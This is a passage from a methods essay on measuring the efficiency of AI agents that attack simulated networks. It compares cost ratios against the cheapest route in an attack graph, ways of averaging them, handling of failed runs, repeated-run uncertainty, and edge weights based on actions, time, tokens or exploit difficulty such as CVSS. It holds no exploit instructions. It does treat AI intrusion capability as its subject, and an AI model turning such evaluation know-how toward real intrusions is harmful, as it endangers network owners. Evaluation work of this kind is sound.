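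SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average capped inverse ratio of the successful runs, so the two parts are easy to separate. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested current models on 180 navigation tasks in Minecraft copies of real places, using a shortest-path search as the reference. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6% of tasks with an SPL of 53.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 73.9% with an SPL of 50.4%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives average inverse ratios of about 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.68 for Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 was slightly more direct when it succeeded, despite its lower SPL. However, the two models solved different sets of tasks, and Cao and colleagues warn that their averages don't compare routes on tasks that both models completed. If Opus 5.5 failed mainly on the mazes, that alone would make its remaining routes look direct.

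Polad, Puzis and Shapira (2019), in *Attack Graph Obfuscation*, come closest to a cost ratio for attacks, although they use it to rate a defence. They add fake vulnerabilities to an attack graph and simulate an attacker who always follows the cheapest route it can see. When an exploit turns out to be fake, the attacker keeps what it has already gained and plans again. The score is the attacker's total cost, including every failed exploit, divided by its cost on the original network. That denominator is the reference cost, because the attacker would have taken the cheapest route there.

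On an 80-host part of a real organisation's network, three carefully placed fakes raised the ratio to 2.1, while it took 219 randomly placed ones to do the same. The simulated attacker plans perfectly with the information it has, so the entire excess comes from being misled. A language-model agent with a total-cost ratio of 2.1 may also have planned well with bad information.

### Pooling several networks

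In a hypothetical example, two networks have reference costs of 2 and 20. Agent A's routes cost 4 on the first network and 20 on the second, and agent B's cost 2 and 30.

| Agent | Ratio on network 1 | Ratio on network 2 | Mean ratio | Total cost ÷ total reference | Geometric mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | 1.5 | 24 ÷ 22 = 1.09 | 1.41 |
| B | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 | 1.25 | 32 ÷ 22 = 1.45 | 1.22 |

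B scores better than A on the mean ratio, which counts both networks equally, but worse on the ratio of totals. Dividing the totals weights each network's ratio by its reference cost, so the second network, where B did badly, counts ten times as much as the first.

Computer scientists debated the same question about processor speeds in the 1980s. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argues that the time a computer needs for a given workload is the ultimate measure of its performance, so an evaluator should add up the times before dividing by a reference. Adding first is right when the test networks resemble a real workload. A security firm that expects to test one small client for every large one, and pays for the agent by the minute, should prefer A. But the sizes of cyber ranges mostly reflect what their designers had time to build, and the largest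 range dominates the sum.

Averaging inverse ratios, as the IPC score and SPL do, can give yet another answer. Agent C has ratios of 1 and 4 on two networks, and agent D has 2 on both. D has the better mean ratio, 2 against 2.5, but C has the better mean inverse ratio, (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625 against 0.5. C's bad run raises its mean ratio sharply, whereas no run, however bad, can lower an agent's inverse ratio by more than 1. An evaluator who reports SPL therefore favours agents that are sometimes perfect over agents that are steadily mediocre, perhaps without noticing.

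The geometric mean gives C and D the same score. It multiplies the *n* ratios together and takes the *n*th root, so C scores √(1 × 4) = 2 and D scores √(2 × 2) = 2. Averaging the logs of the ratios and exponentiating the result gives the same number. Using inverse ratios gives the reciprocal, ½ for both agents, so the choice between ratios and inverse ratios never changes which agent is ahead. *How not to lie with statistics*, a 1986 article by Fleming and Wallace, recommends the geometric mean for benchmark results divided by a reference, because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions.

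A further advantage of the geometric mean for attack graphs is that errors in the reference costs cannot change the ranking. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the agent's costs divided by that of the reference costs, and the divisor is the same for every agent. With the mean ratio, a newly discovered route can reverse the order. Suppose someone finds a route that costs 8 on the second network in the table, where the best known route cost 20. A's ratios become 2 and 2.5, with a mean of 2.25, and B's become 1 and 3.75, with a mean of 2.375. A is now ahead, although neither agent changed its route. The geometric means rise to 2.24 for A and 1.94 for B, and B keeps the same relative lead. Since the reference is usually the cheapest *known* route, this is a strong reason to rank agents by the geometric mean.

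Smith objects that the geometric mean ranks consistently but wrongly, because it isn't proportional to the time anybody spends. In an example he takes from Fleming and Wallace, one processor is the fastest of three by the geometric mean and the slowest by average time. Similarly, in the table above, B wins on the geometric mean but spends 32 against A's 24. An evaluator who cares about total spending should report the totals as well. The ranking by totals also stays the same when a reference cost changes, because every agent's total is divided by the same number.

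### Runs that fail

A failed run has no route to the goal and so no cost ratio. Leaving such runs out can put the agents in the wrong order, as in this example with five networks:

| Agent | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Mean ratio of successes | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | failed | failed | 1.4 | 60% | 0.43 |
| F | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 2.34 | 100% | 0.61 |

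F matches or beats E on every network, but E has the better mean ratio because F also solved the two hard networks, where it needed detours. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), which evaluates how agents use tools, calls this survivorship bias and suggests multiplying accuracy by efficiency, much as SPL does.

The 2023 planning results show how much the choice matters. A program called Vanir has scores in only five of the ten domains. Its total over those five is 342.6, compared with 306.7 for the winner, GOFAI. Over all ten, Vanir's total is still 342.6, because the missing domains add nothing, while GOFAI's is 508.5.

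Counting failed runs at their actual cost is no better, because an agent that gives up early then appears efficient. In *Mine Odyssey*, Gemini 3.8 Flash travelled the shortest average distance of any model, about 620 blocks against 1,033 for GPT-6 Astra, but completed only 26.7% of its tasks. An evaluator could instead give each failure a large penalty ratio such as 10, but Dolan and Moré point out in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* that the choice of penalty is subjective. They also reject the common practice of dropping every problem that any program failed to solve, because it discards the successes of the most reliable programs.

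If failed attempts add to the cost and the attacker can start again, the total cost per success is also useful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs on the example network. Each success takes 30 minutes and each of the 6 failures takes 50. The ratio for the successful runs alone is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25, where 24 minutes is the reference cost. Including the failures, the agent spent 120 + 300 = 420 minutes on 4 successes, or 105 minutes per success, which is 4.4 times the reference cost. This figure assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That is reasonable on a range that resets between runs, but much less so against defenders who noticed the first attempt.

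The evaluator should report the success rate with every cost ratio, because no single adjustment makes it unnecessary. When two agents have solved different networks, the evaluator should also compare them on the networks both solved. On networks 1 to 3, F averages 1.23 and E averages 1.4, so F correctly ranks ahead of E.

### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré proposed a way to show efficiency and reliability together without a penalty or an average. A performance profile gives, for every factor τ (tau), the share of problems that a program solved at a cost ratio of τ or less:

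**profile at τ = number of problems with a ratio of at most τ ÷ number of all problems**

Failed problems stay in the denominator and never enter the numerator. For agents E and F the profiles are:

| Agent | τ = 1 | τ = 1.2 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 3 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| F | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The left end of each profile is the share of networks on which the agent found the cheapest route. As τ grows, the profile levels off at the agent's success rate. F's profile is never below E's, so F is at least as good as E however much inefficiency the evaluator tolerates.

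The curves often cross. When Dolan and Moré compared four optimisation programs on a set of engineering problems, LOQO was the fastest on 61% of them, but SNOPT eventually solved over 90%. A third program, MINOS, was the best choice for someone who needed to solve 75% of the problems as efficiently as possible. An average would have hidden these differences. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes the method's main advantage as combining speed and success rate, and the method is still among the most widely used in that field.

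Dolan and Moré divide each program's time by the best time among the programs compared, because they have no independent minimum. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, show that this can mislead when there are more than two programs. In their example with five problems, program C solves three within twice the best time and program B solves two. After they remove program A, which was the fastest on four of the five, B solves all five within twice the best remaining time and C still solves three. A reference cost from an attack graph avoids this problem, because each agent's profile then depends only on its own runs and the graph. Errors in the graph still shift the profiles, and can shift one agent's more than another's.

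Changing the result on one of *n* problems moves a profile by at most 1 ÷ *n*. Dolan and Moré list this stability as a strength, and it is when there are dozens of problems. But with five networks, one lucky run can move the profile by 20 percentage points.

### Repeated runs and uncertainty

Language-model agents vary from run to run, so a published score needs a range. The width of that range depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do if it attacked the same networks again or how it would do on new networks of the same kind. Repeating runs helps a great deal with the first question but only a little with the second.

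Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the difference on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each with two different prompts. The natural shortcut is to treat all of a model's runs as independent. It gave ranges about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the same problems. With correct ranges, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. The underlying formula also works for log ratios:

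**variance of the average = (variance between networks + variance between runs ÷ runs per network) ÷ number of networks**

Suppose the variance between networks is 0.8 and the variance between runs on the same network is 0.4. With one run on each of five networks, the variance of the mean score is (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.24. Ten runs on each of the five networks reduce it to 0.168. One run on each of ten networks reduces it to 0.12, with a fifth as many runs. On Zhou and colleagues' problems, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the ranges by at most 23%.

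Cyber ranges probably reward repetition more. The programming models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. AISI's results of 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts lie in the middle, where luck matters most. Networks are also far more expensive than runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per problem from the costs of both:

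**best number of runs = √[(variance between runs × cost of a network) ÷ (variance between networks × cost of a run)]**

If a new network costs 1,000 times as much as a run, the variances above give √500, or about 22 runs per network. A factor of 1,000 is plausible, since Zero Energy took five months to build and a typical solve by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. For a smaller budget, about ten runs per network is reasonable, because *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how much reasoning scores vary, found that the typical 95% range narrowed sharply over the first ten or so runs and slowly after that. Two or three runs per network are enough for a first estimate of how much of the variation comes from runs and how much from networks.

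To calculate a range for the score on new networks, the evaluator can use a two-stage bootstrap. A program draws networks at random from those in the test, allowing repeats, then draws runs from each chosen network in the same way and computes the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the range. To compare two agents, the program should draw the same networks for both, so that a hard network counts against both agents in the same round. To calculate a range for the tested networks only, the program keeps the networks fixed and redraws only the runs.

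An average over only a few networks is very uncertain. Agent F's geometric mean over its five networks is 1.93, but a standard 95% interval, computed on the log ratios and converted back, runs from about 0.8 to 4.5. On networks like these, F could be nearly perfect or could typically need more than four times the minimum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that in reinforcement learning, where there are also few runs per task, conclusions from single averages often differed substantially from those of a fuller analysis. It recommends reporting intervals and performance profiles instead.

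Success rates need the same care, even when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would also do that about one time in twenty.

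## Weighting edges by actions and by time

The simplest method gives every action a weight of 1, so the cost of a route is the number of its edges. The evaluator doesn't have to measure anything, and two evaluators with the same log and graph get the same result. But the evaluator has to decide what counts as one action, and that decision can change the score severalfold.

### What counts as one action

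*Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) connects Core IMPACT to a planning program and prints part of a plan for reaching a machine deep inside a test network. The plan has 19 lines, five of which are exploits. The first line marks the attacker's own computer as under the attacker's control. The next four lines cover the first exploit. Two connect to the target, one runs the exploit and one records that the target is compromised. The plan also includes four pivots, in which the attacker uses a newly compromised machine as the base for the next attack. The attack is therefore 19 actions long if every line counts, 5 if only exploits count, and 9 if exploits and pivots both count.

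Suppose an agent carries out this attack and its log shows 15 commands. Dividing 15 by the plan's 19 lines gives a ratio of 0.79, and dividing it by the plan's five exploits gives 3. Neither ratio is meaningful, because the plan isn't measured in commands. The evaluator must count both in the same unit, such as exploits. If the agent used six exploits and the plan needs five, the ratio is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2.

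Adding alternatives to the graph doesn't cause this problem. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues wrote a separate version of each exploit for each operating system it works on, which turned almost 300 remote exploits into about 1,800 actions. This makes the graph much larger but doesn't lengthen any route, because the attacker needs only one version per target. The number of actions on a route changes only when the evaluator splits an action into successive steps.

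The log of a language-model agent offers at least three units besides the graph edge. A model turn is one response from the model, a tool call is one request from the model to the harness, and a shell command is one instruction to the computer. In this invented example, two agents take the same route:

| Unit | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Graph edges | 3 | 3 |
| Model turns | 30 | 6 |
| Tool calls | 30 | 8 |
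| Shell commands | 30 | 60 |

Agent G enters one command at a time, while agent H writes scripts. H looks five times as efficient as G by model turns and half as efficient by shell commands. A script that tries a password on 50 machines is a single tool call, although it makes 50 login attempts. A single command can also involve just as many actions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable server, and some of their commands ran a tool to copy a whole database. Each of these counted as one command, but many ran until the harness stopped them after five minutes.

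Turns can also contain no action, so a count of turns depends partly on the harness. Erdem's harness ran at most one command per turn, but it used some turns to remind the model of the required format, tell it to stop repeating itself or push it to the next phase of the attack. It also refused to run certain dangerous commands and sent back a warning instead.

Simulators have a similar problem. CAGE 4, a simulated network that researchers use to test automated defenders, asks each agent for an action at every step, although one action can last several steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) shows that the simulator drops any order an agent gives while it is still busy. In one test, an agent ordered four more restorations of a machine while still carrying out an earlier one. Each extra order lowered its score by a point, although none of them changed which actions it executed. A cost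 ratio should count executed actions, so the evaluator needs a log of the actions that ran as well as the ones the agent ordered.

Even with a careful reference, the step count depends on what counts as a step. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) finds the shortest human solution to each of 369 desktop tasks and counts its steps in two ways. The first counts every click or text entry as a step, while the second groups actions that a person could do after a single look at the screen. Grouping reduces the average from 13.2 steps to 4.5 for spreadsheet tasks, and from 2.8 to 2.0 for image editing. The paper scores agents with an inverse ratio that also penalises steps wasted on failed tasks. The best agent scored 15.6% with the first count and 9.6% with the second. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but grouping actions lowers scores much more on some kinds of task than on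 others.

On a cyber range, the minimum number of turns depends on how much the harness allows in one turn. If someone who knew the route could write the whole attack as one script, the minimum would be 1. The number of edges is a property of the network and the graph, so it is the best unit for the cost ratio. The evaluator can report tool calls per edge separately to measure how efficiently the agent carries out each action. To calculate the ratio in tool calls, someone would have to carry out the cheapest route through the same harness and count the calls.

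A scan belongs on the cheapest route only if the exploit requires it. In *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), a simulator for training attackers and defenders, a basic exploit fails unless the attacker has already scanned the target, and a scripted attacker that skipped the scans never compromised anything. The cheapest route there includes the scan as an edge. On a live range, many exploits work without a prior scan. For those exploits, the cheapest route leaves out the scan, but any scans the agent runs still count toward its total cost.

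### Action costs in simulators

Most simulators let the user choose a cost for each action. NASim, an open-source network attack simulator, comes from a thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which explains that the cost can represent time, skill, money or noise; the simulator doesn't specify which. In the "tiny" example network in NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios*, every action costs 1, so the total cost is the number of actions. In NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, the three exploits cost 1, 2 and 3, a scan for the operating system costs 2 and the other scans cost 1. The page gives no unit for these numbers.

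*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) extends NASim and sets the cost of a scan at 1 and an exploit at 3, because exploits need more computation, run a higher risk of detection and may disrupt the target. The exploit cost therefore combines three different weights in one number. With these costs, a route of five scans and one exploit is cheaper than a route of three exploits, at 8 against 9. If an exploit cost 2, the three-exploit route would be cheaper, at 6 against 7. No measurement can settle whether 2 or 3 is right, because the number has no unit.

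If the weights measure time, 3 is probably too low for an exploit. The 2019 thesis compared the simulator with virtual machines, which ran about 4 scans or 0.3 exploits per second, so an exploit took about 13 times as long as a scan.

The rewards in these simulators are also a poor substitute for a cost ratio. NASim subtracts the cost of the agent's actions from the value of the machines it takes over, and Simon and colleagues set that value at 100 for each of the two goal machines. If we ignore smaller rewards, an agent whose actions cost 10 gets 190 and one whose actions cost 20 gets 180, so doubling the cost lowers the reward by only about 5%.

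Jankowski gives every action in NetForge RL an energy cost and a duration in ticks of the simulator's clock. One exploit uses 5 units of energy and takes 5 ticks, while another uses only 4 units but takes 6 ticks. An evaluator can calculate separate ratios for energy and time as long as the two numbers haven't been merged.

### Measuring how long an edge takes

Minutes have the advantage that an evaluator can measure them. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues took average running times from Core IMPACT's test suite and told the planner to minimise the total. This also solves the problem of the 19 lines, because in their printed definitions an exploit adds its running time to the total, while the connection and bookkeeping lines add nothing.

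Core Security obtained such data by running its exploits every night in a lab of more than 748 virtual machines. Few evaluators could match that, but they need times only for the edges of one range. They can write a script for each action, run it several times on freshly reset machines and take the average. The script contains no language model, so it measures only the running time of the action. Averages work better here than medians because the average times of the edges add up to the average time of the route, which is generally not true of medians.

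An evaluator has to time the reference route under the same conditions as the agents' runs. In Erdem's experiment, one tool saved its scan results and reused them in later runs. Only the first run on each of the two servers started without saved results, and the other 398 each completed that step an estimated 5 to 30 seconds faster. If an evaluator timed the reference route without saved results and the agents had them, an agent could score below 1 without finding a faster route.

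### What goes into an agent's time

An agent's elapsed time includes tool running time, the model's response time, any waiting for events on the network, and retries. Suppose an agent on the example network takes route Q, which needs 24 minutes of tool time and, in this run, another 48 minutes of model response time. The reference is 24 minutes. Counting only tool time gives a score of 24 ÷ 24 = 1.0, which shows that the agent chose the fastest route. Counting all elapsed time gives 72 ÷ 24 = 3.0, because the attack took three times as long as the tools needed.

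The size of the difference depends on the model and the task. In Erdem's runs, model responses took a median of 4.5% of the elapsed time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 11.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for a small Qwen model on a local computer. Tools took most of the rest. The split is quite different for other kinds of agent. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes 40–45% of the time to the model, 13–24% to tools and 31–48% to starting up the agent and its environment. For the desktop agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, calls to large models took most of the time. Erdem's models were all small or old by the time of the experiment in March 2026, and a model that reasons at length before each command would probably take a larger share of the time.

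Response time says little about the route. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models it as a delay before the first token plus the time to produce the rest:

**response time = delay before the first token + tokens in the response ÷ tokens per second**

With a delay of 2 seconds and a speed of 50 tokens per second, a response of 1,000 tokens takes 2 + 20 = 22 seconds. On hardware that generates tokens twice as fast, the same response takes 12 seconds, so the agent's elapsed time falls even though its actions are the same. A busy provider can increase elapsed time. During Erdem's tests of Claude Sonnet 4, 91 of 1,135 calls failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. If the harness had waited and retried, more of those runs might have finished, but their scores would have included the waiting time.

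Fewer model calls don't guarantee a shorter run either. When Peng and colleagues compared penetration-testing frameworks on the challenges they solved, CTFSOLVER had the shortest times despite making many model calls. VulnBot made far fewer calls than another framework but took longer. It opened a new remote connection for every execution, and whenever a command waited for input that never came, VulnBot waited up to 120 seconds before moving on. Erdem's harness allowed 300 seconds, so the same mistake could delay an agent there by up to three minutes more.

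The tool clock is the better choice for the cost ratio because the reference contains no model response time. A ratio based on elapsed time is harder to interpret, partly because response time adds overhead that can hide differences between routes. The tool clock should include any waiting that the route requires, such as waiting for a scheduled task to run. Retries count toward the total cost of the run. If an action can fail even on a known machine, the reference needs an expected cost too. Elapsed time is still worth reporting, since defenders can use it to judge how long they would have to react. The evaluator should publish it in minutes, along with the hardware or provider, the time limit for commands and the share of the time spent on model responses.

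### Parallel agents

When several agents attack a network together, elapsed time and total work are no longer the same. In the earlier example of a login that needs both a password and a network position, one agent needs 13 minutes if the edge weights are in minutes. Two agents can work on getting the password and the network position in parallel and finish in 12 minutes, but their total work is still 13 minutes.

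The evaluator has to measure the reference time the same way as the agents' time. If the evaluator adds up the working time of all the agents, the reference is the set of steps with the least total working time, 13 minutes. If the evaluator measures elapsed time, the reference is the shortest time in which the same number of agents could finish, 12 minutes for two. Dividing elapsed time by the working-time reference could give a perfect team a ratio of 12 ÷ 13 = 0.92 instead of 1.

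The elapsed-time reference is easier to calculate when there are enough agents. An action can start as soon as the last of its requirements is ready, so counting only the slowest requirement gives the exact time for an unlimited number of agents that don't get in each other's way. The evaluator doesn't have to search through sets of things the attacker holds. For a single agent, the same shortcut gives only a lower bound. If there are fewer agents than branches, the evaluator also has to schedule the work, which makes the problem harder again.

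Parallel agents can also finish sooner by doing more work. With the three identical servers from the earlier example, a single agent has an average ratio of 2. Three agents can test all the servers at once and always finish in 5 minutes, so their elapsed-time ratio is 1. But they do 15 minutes of work in total, so their total-work ratio is 3. Whether they are more efficient than the single agent depends on whether time or computing power is scarce.

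Planning researchers have used elapsed time as an objective for years. In ICAPS's *Temporal Satisficing track* at the 2008 International Planning Competition, programs had to minimise the makespan, the time from the start of a plan to its end. Actions had durations and could overlap, so a plan with more actions could finish sooner than one with fewer. Jankowski reports speed in two units for a similar reason. With four agents acting at once, NetForge RL's fast version runs 250,000 environment steps per second, or a million agent steps, and counting agent steps as environment steps would inflate the result fourfold. An evaluation of parallel intrusion agents should likewise report elapsed time, total work and the number of agents.

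### Routes that are open only at certain times

Some edges exist for only part of the day. In Active Directory networks, a computer keeps login data in memory while a user is signed in, and an attacker who controls the computer can steal that data. The edge from the computer to the user's account disappears some time after the user signs off. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) models such networks as graphs in which each edge lists the times when it is open. In the thesis's real login records, these edges are more common during working hours, and a typical employee's session lasts about eight hours.

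A route through such a graph has to follow its edges in order of time, and the attacker may have to wait. In one of Ngo's examples, the attacker moves at times 1, 2 and 4, and each move takes one unit of time. The attacker arrives at time 5, after three units of moving and one of waiting. A snapshot of the network taken at time 2 wouldn't show this route because the last edge didn't exist yet, so an evaluator who builds the reference graph from a single snapshot could miss the fastest route.

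The right reference is the earliest possible arrival time minus the run's start time. Ngo calculates earliest arrivals with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that labels each node with the earliest time the attacker could be there. If an edge is closed, the algorithm adds the wait until it opens. This works because an attacker who reaches a node too soon can wait there, so arriving early never hurts. Ngo's version is also faster on large networks because it uses the fact that most edges in an Active Directory graph are always open.

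The start time can change the score a lot. Suppose the last action on route Q of the example network works only while an administrator is signed in, from 9:00 to 17:00. Route P is always open and takes 60 minutes. An agent that takes route P gets these ratios:

| Start of run | Fastest arrival by route Q | Reference | Ratio for route P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 68 minutes (44 of them waiting) | 60 minutes | 1 |
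| 8:30 | 38 minutes (14 of them waiting) | 38 minutes | 1.58 |
| 10:00 | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.5 |

Taking route P is right at 8:00 but wrong at 10:00, even though the agent does the same thing each time. To compare agents fairly, the evaluator has to start every run at the same time on the range's clock and repeat the same schedule of logins. The schedule is part of the reference graph, so the evaluator should publish it too.

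The reference also assumes that the attacker knows the schedule in advance. Ngo makes this assumption because the thesis is about placing decoys to give defenders as much warning as possible in the worst case. A real agent can't know when an administrator will sign in. If an agent waits for an hour, its log may not show whether it is being patient or is stuck.

### Tokens and money

Evaluators often report tokens and money, which are easy to measure for a whole run. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) multiplies the tokens its agent used by GPT-5's prices at the time: $1.25 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and $0.125 per million input tokens that the provider had cached (saved from an earlier call). *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) compares CHECKMATE with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 20 tasks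 that both completed. CHECKMATE averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, which was 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code. These figures help compare agents, but they don't give the cost of any single action.

Assigning tokens to edges is difficult because the model usually receives the whole history of the run again at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The tenth turn then sends 20,000 tokens and the hundredth sends 200,000. For *n* turns the total is:

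**input tokens = 2,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

Over 100 turns this comes to 10.1 million tokens, or about $12.60 at $1.25 per million. An edge that takes ten turns costs about $0.14 at the start of the run and $2.39 at the end, 17 times as much for the same action. Caching reduces the factor to about 7 if the provider has saved everything except each turn's 2,000 new tokens. Abhyankar and colleagues observed this quadratic growth in the cost of a desktop agent. They also found that later steps could take three times as long as early ones, so weighting by elapsed time has the same problem to a lesser degree.

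Dijkstra's algorithm requires edge weights that don't depend on the agent's earlier actions, but the number of tokens used on an edge does. It is also unclear which edge the tokens should count toward when the model spends a turn planning the whole attack or reading a file that becomes useful an hour later. Finally, a script that already contains the cheapest route uses no tokens, so the reference value would be zero and the ratio undefined.

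An evaluator who wants a money ratio can divide each agent's cost by the lowest cost of any agent that solved the same network. That lowest cost changes whenever a cheaper agent enters the comparison or a provider changes its prices, and the ratio doesn't show whether the cheaper agent took a better route. Dollars and tokens per run, reported next to the cost ratio with the prices and date, are easier to interpret.

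## Weighting edges by exploit difficulty

Running time is a poor measure of how hard an action is. An exploit that took an expert a week to write may run in seconds. In the example network, the second action on route P takes 40 minutes to carry out, but an expert would need 8 hours to work out how to do it. An evaluator needs a weight that reflects those 8 hours to tell whether an agent picked an easy route or a hard one.

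### What difficulty can mean

Difficulty could mean the hours a human expert needs, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the skill that an action demands. Hours suit a cost ratio best because they can be added and divided. Route P needs 9 expert hours and route R, the cheapest, needs 4, so P's ratio is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. A Windows specialist may need an hour for an action that takes a web specialist a day, so the evaluator should state what background the estimate assumes, and whether the hours include finding the weakness or only exploiting it.

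Probabilities multiply along a route, so a chance of success must first be converted into a weight that can be added, using the negative logarithm. Suppose half of all professional testers would manage each of two steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the other. A quarter of them would manage both. Each step has a weight of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the route costs 1.39. If the best route is a single step that half the testers would manage, the ratio is 1.39 ÷ 0.69 = 2. With this weight, a ratio of 2 means the chance of completing the route is the square of the best available chance. A step that everybody manages has a weight of zero, so if a route consists only of such steps, the reference cost is zero and the ratio is undefined.

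The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. That chance depends on what attackers want as well as on what they can do, so it isn't a measure of exploit difficulty. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, explain that flaws in power-substation equipment get very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from them. The scores also depend on the forecast period. When Hellsten and colleagues extended the forecast to a year, the median for 113 flaws rose from 0.03 to 0.35.

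### Why grades can't be added

Skill is usually graded on a scale such as low, medium or high. These grades have an order but no fixed distances between them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives an example in *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*. A flaw that attackers are actively exploiting ranks above one with only a proof of concept, but subtracting one grade from the other is meaningless.

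Numbering the grades doesn't help, because many numberings fit the same order. Suppose route S has three medium steps and route T has one high step and one low step:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Route S | Route T | Ratio for S | Ratio for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1.17 |

Both numberings put the grades in the right order, but each makes a different route cheaper. To choose between them, the evaluator has to know how many medium steps equal one high step, which can't be determined from the grades.

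### CVSS scores as weights

Public databases list a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10 for most known flaws, which makes CVSS the most obvious source of weights. However, this number, called the base score, is unsuitable because it doesn't measure difficulty alone. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows that it combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. If two exploits are equally difficult, the more damaging one gets the higher score.

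The exploitability part looks more promising. In version 3 it is:

**exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

Each factor is a number that stands for a grade. Attack complexity, for example, is high if the attack needs conditions that the attacker can't control, and low otherwise. A higher result means an easier exploit, so the evaluator would have to reverse the scale.

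Two of the factors, privileges required and attack vector, duplicate what the attack graph already contains. If an exploit needs an ordinary user account, the graph has an earlier edge for getting one, so a weight that includes "privileges required" counts the difficulty of getting the account twice. Attack vector, which records whether the attacker must already be on the same machine or network, has the same problem. Attack complexity is closest to what the evaluator wants, but it has only two grades. CVSS also rates only software flaws, so it has no score for logging in with a stolen password.

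Different versions of the standard also give very different scores. Hellsten and colleagues compared the exploitability scores of the same 113 flaws and found an average of 8.26 under version 2 and 2.89 under version 3, although the rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.86). If the edge weight is 1 ÷ exploitability, the hardest flaw in the set has 2.9 times the weight of the easiest under version 2 and 4.9 times under version 3. Subtracting each score from the maximum is no better, because it gives the easiest exploits a weight of zero.

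The numbers assigned to the grades are largely a convention. For example, records kept by CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the standard, show that high complexity had the value 0.8 and low complexity had 1.0 in the first version. In 2006 the group approved a proposal for a medium grade, which was given the value 0.8, and high complexity dropped to 0.6. With reciprocal weights, this change would have raised the weight of a high-complexity exploit from 1.25 to 1.67 times that of a low-complexity one, even though the exploit was no harder.

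Art Manion of CERT/CC, who contributed to CVSS, described the method on a slide in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) as having experts rank flaws by severity, "then create math to fit". For version 4, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of grades into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and used the comparisons to order them from least to most severe. A score based on such an order can be good for telling which of two flaws is worse, but a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

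Adding scores along a route could also make a string of trivial exploits look as hard as a single exploit that needs a top researcher. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), a paper on combining CVSS scores for software made of many components, warns that arithmetic methods can similarly make several minor flaws count as much as one severe flaw.

CERT/CC uses no numbers in its own system for deciding which software flaws to fix first. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and that the management of software flaws doesn't yet meet either condition. A cyber range can meet both, because the evaluator controls the network, can pay experts to attempt each edge, and can publish the unit of measurement.

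### SOLVE+

Paying experts to attempt every edge is expensive, so the evaluator may prefer a structured judgement. The testing firm Irregular published a system for this in 2026. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* divides an operation into steps and rates the difficulty of each for six capabilities:

- finding vulnerabilities in code
- developing working exploits
- gathering intelligence about the target
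- operational security, which means avoiding detection
- social engineering, or deceiving people
- planning and orchestration, which Irregular rates once for the whole operation

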